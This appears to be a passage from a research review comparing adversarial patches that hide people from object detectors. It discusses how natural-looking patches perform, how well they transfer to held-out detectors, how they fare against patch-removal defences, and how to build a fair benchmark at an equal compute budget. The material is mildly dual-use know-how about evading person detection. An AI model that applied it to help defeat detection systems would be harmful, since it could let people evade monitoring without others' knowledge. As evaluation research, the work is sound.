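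Natural-looking patches are much less effective on the surrogate. In the defence benchmark, undefended detectors scored 71 and 73 against the two dog-like patches, compared with 34 and 37 against AdvPatch and T-SEA. The dog-like patches lowered scores by about 20 points from the clean average, which is no larger than the drop a grey square caused on several detectors in Huang and colleagues' tests, so covering the person might explain most of the effect.

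Looking natural helped these patches evade removal, and SAC had almost no effect on them. But they were so weak even without a defence that T-SEA still did more damage than GNAP under all four defences in the table. DM-NAP beat T-SEA only under NAPGuard.

Constraining a patch's appearance may weaken the attack less on held-out detectors. Removing the picture constraint from MVPatch improved the attack by about seven points on Faster R-CNN and six on SSD. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the natural-looking NAP transferred better than AdvPatch. Restricting the patterns a patch can take may reduce overfitting, as learning theory suggests. However, AdvPatch was a weak baseline in those tests, because it was barely stronger than random noise on its own surrogate.

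### A comparison at equal budget

A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of computing rather than the same number of epochs. If the detectors are similar in size, 154,000 gradient passes would allow 2,000 epochs for a self-ensemble on one detector, 1,000 for a loss ensemble of two, or 500 for the Common Weakness Attack. If the detectors differ in size, the comparison would need to count arithmetic operations instead of passes.

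A fair comparison would use the same patch area, training images, starting pattern and smoothness weight for every method. It would also give each method the same number of trials to tune its learning rate and schedule, since better tuning alone produced 73% of T-SEA's gain with YOLOv2. Researchers would tune on a separate group of validation detectors and use the test detectors only once, at the end. The test group should include recent one-stage, two-stage and transformer-based detectors from families not used as surrogates.

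The results would list surrogates and held-out detectors separately, with grey and random-noise controls, and give both mAP and the share of people left without any box. Five seeds for each of the three methods would mean 15 patches. At the speed Bayer and colleagues report, training them would take about 700 hours, or 29 days, on one graphics card. Scoring the patches at intervals during training would also show whether a method produces a stronger patch or only reaches the same strength sooner.
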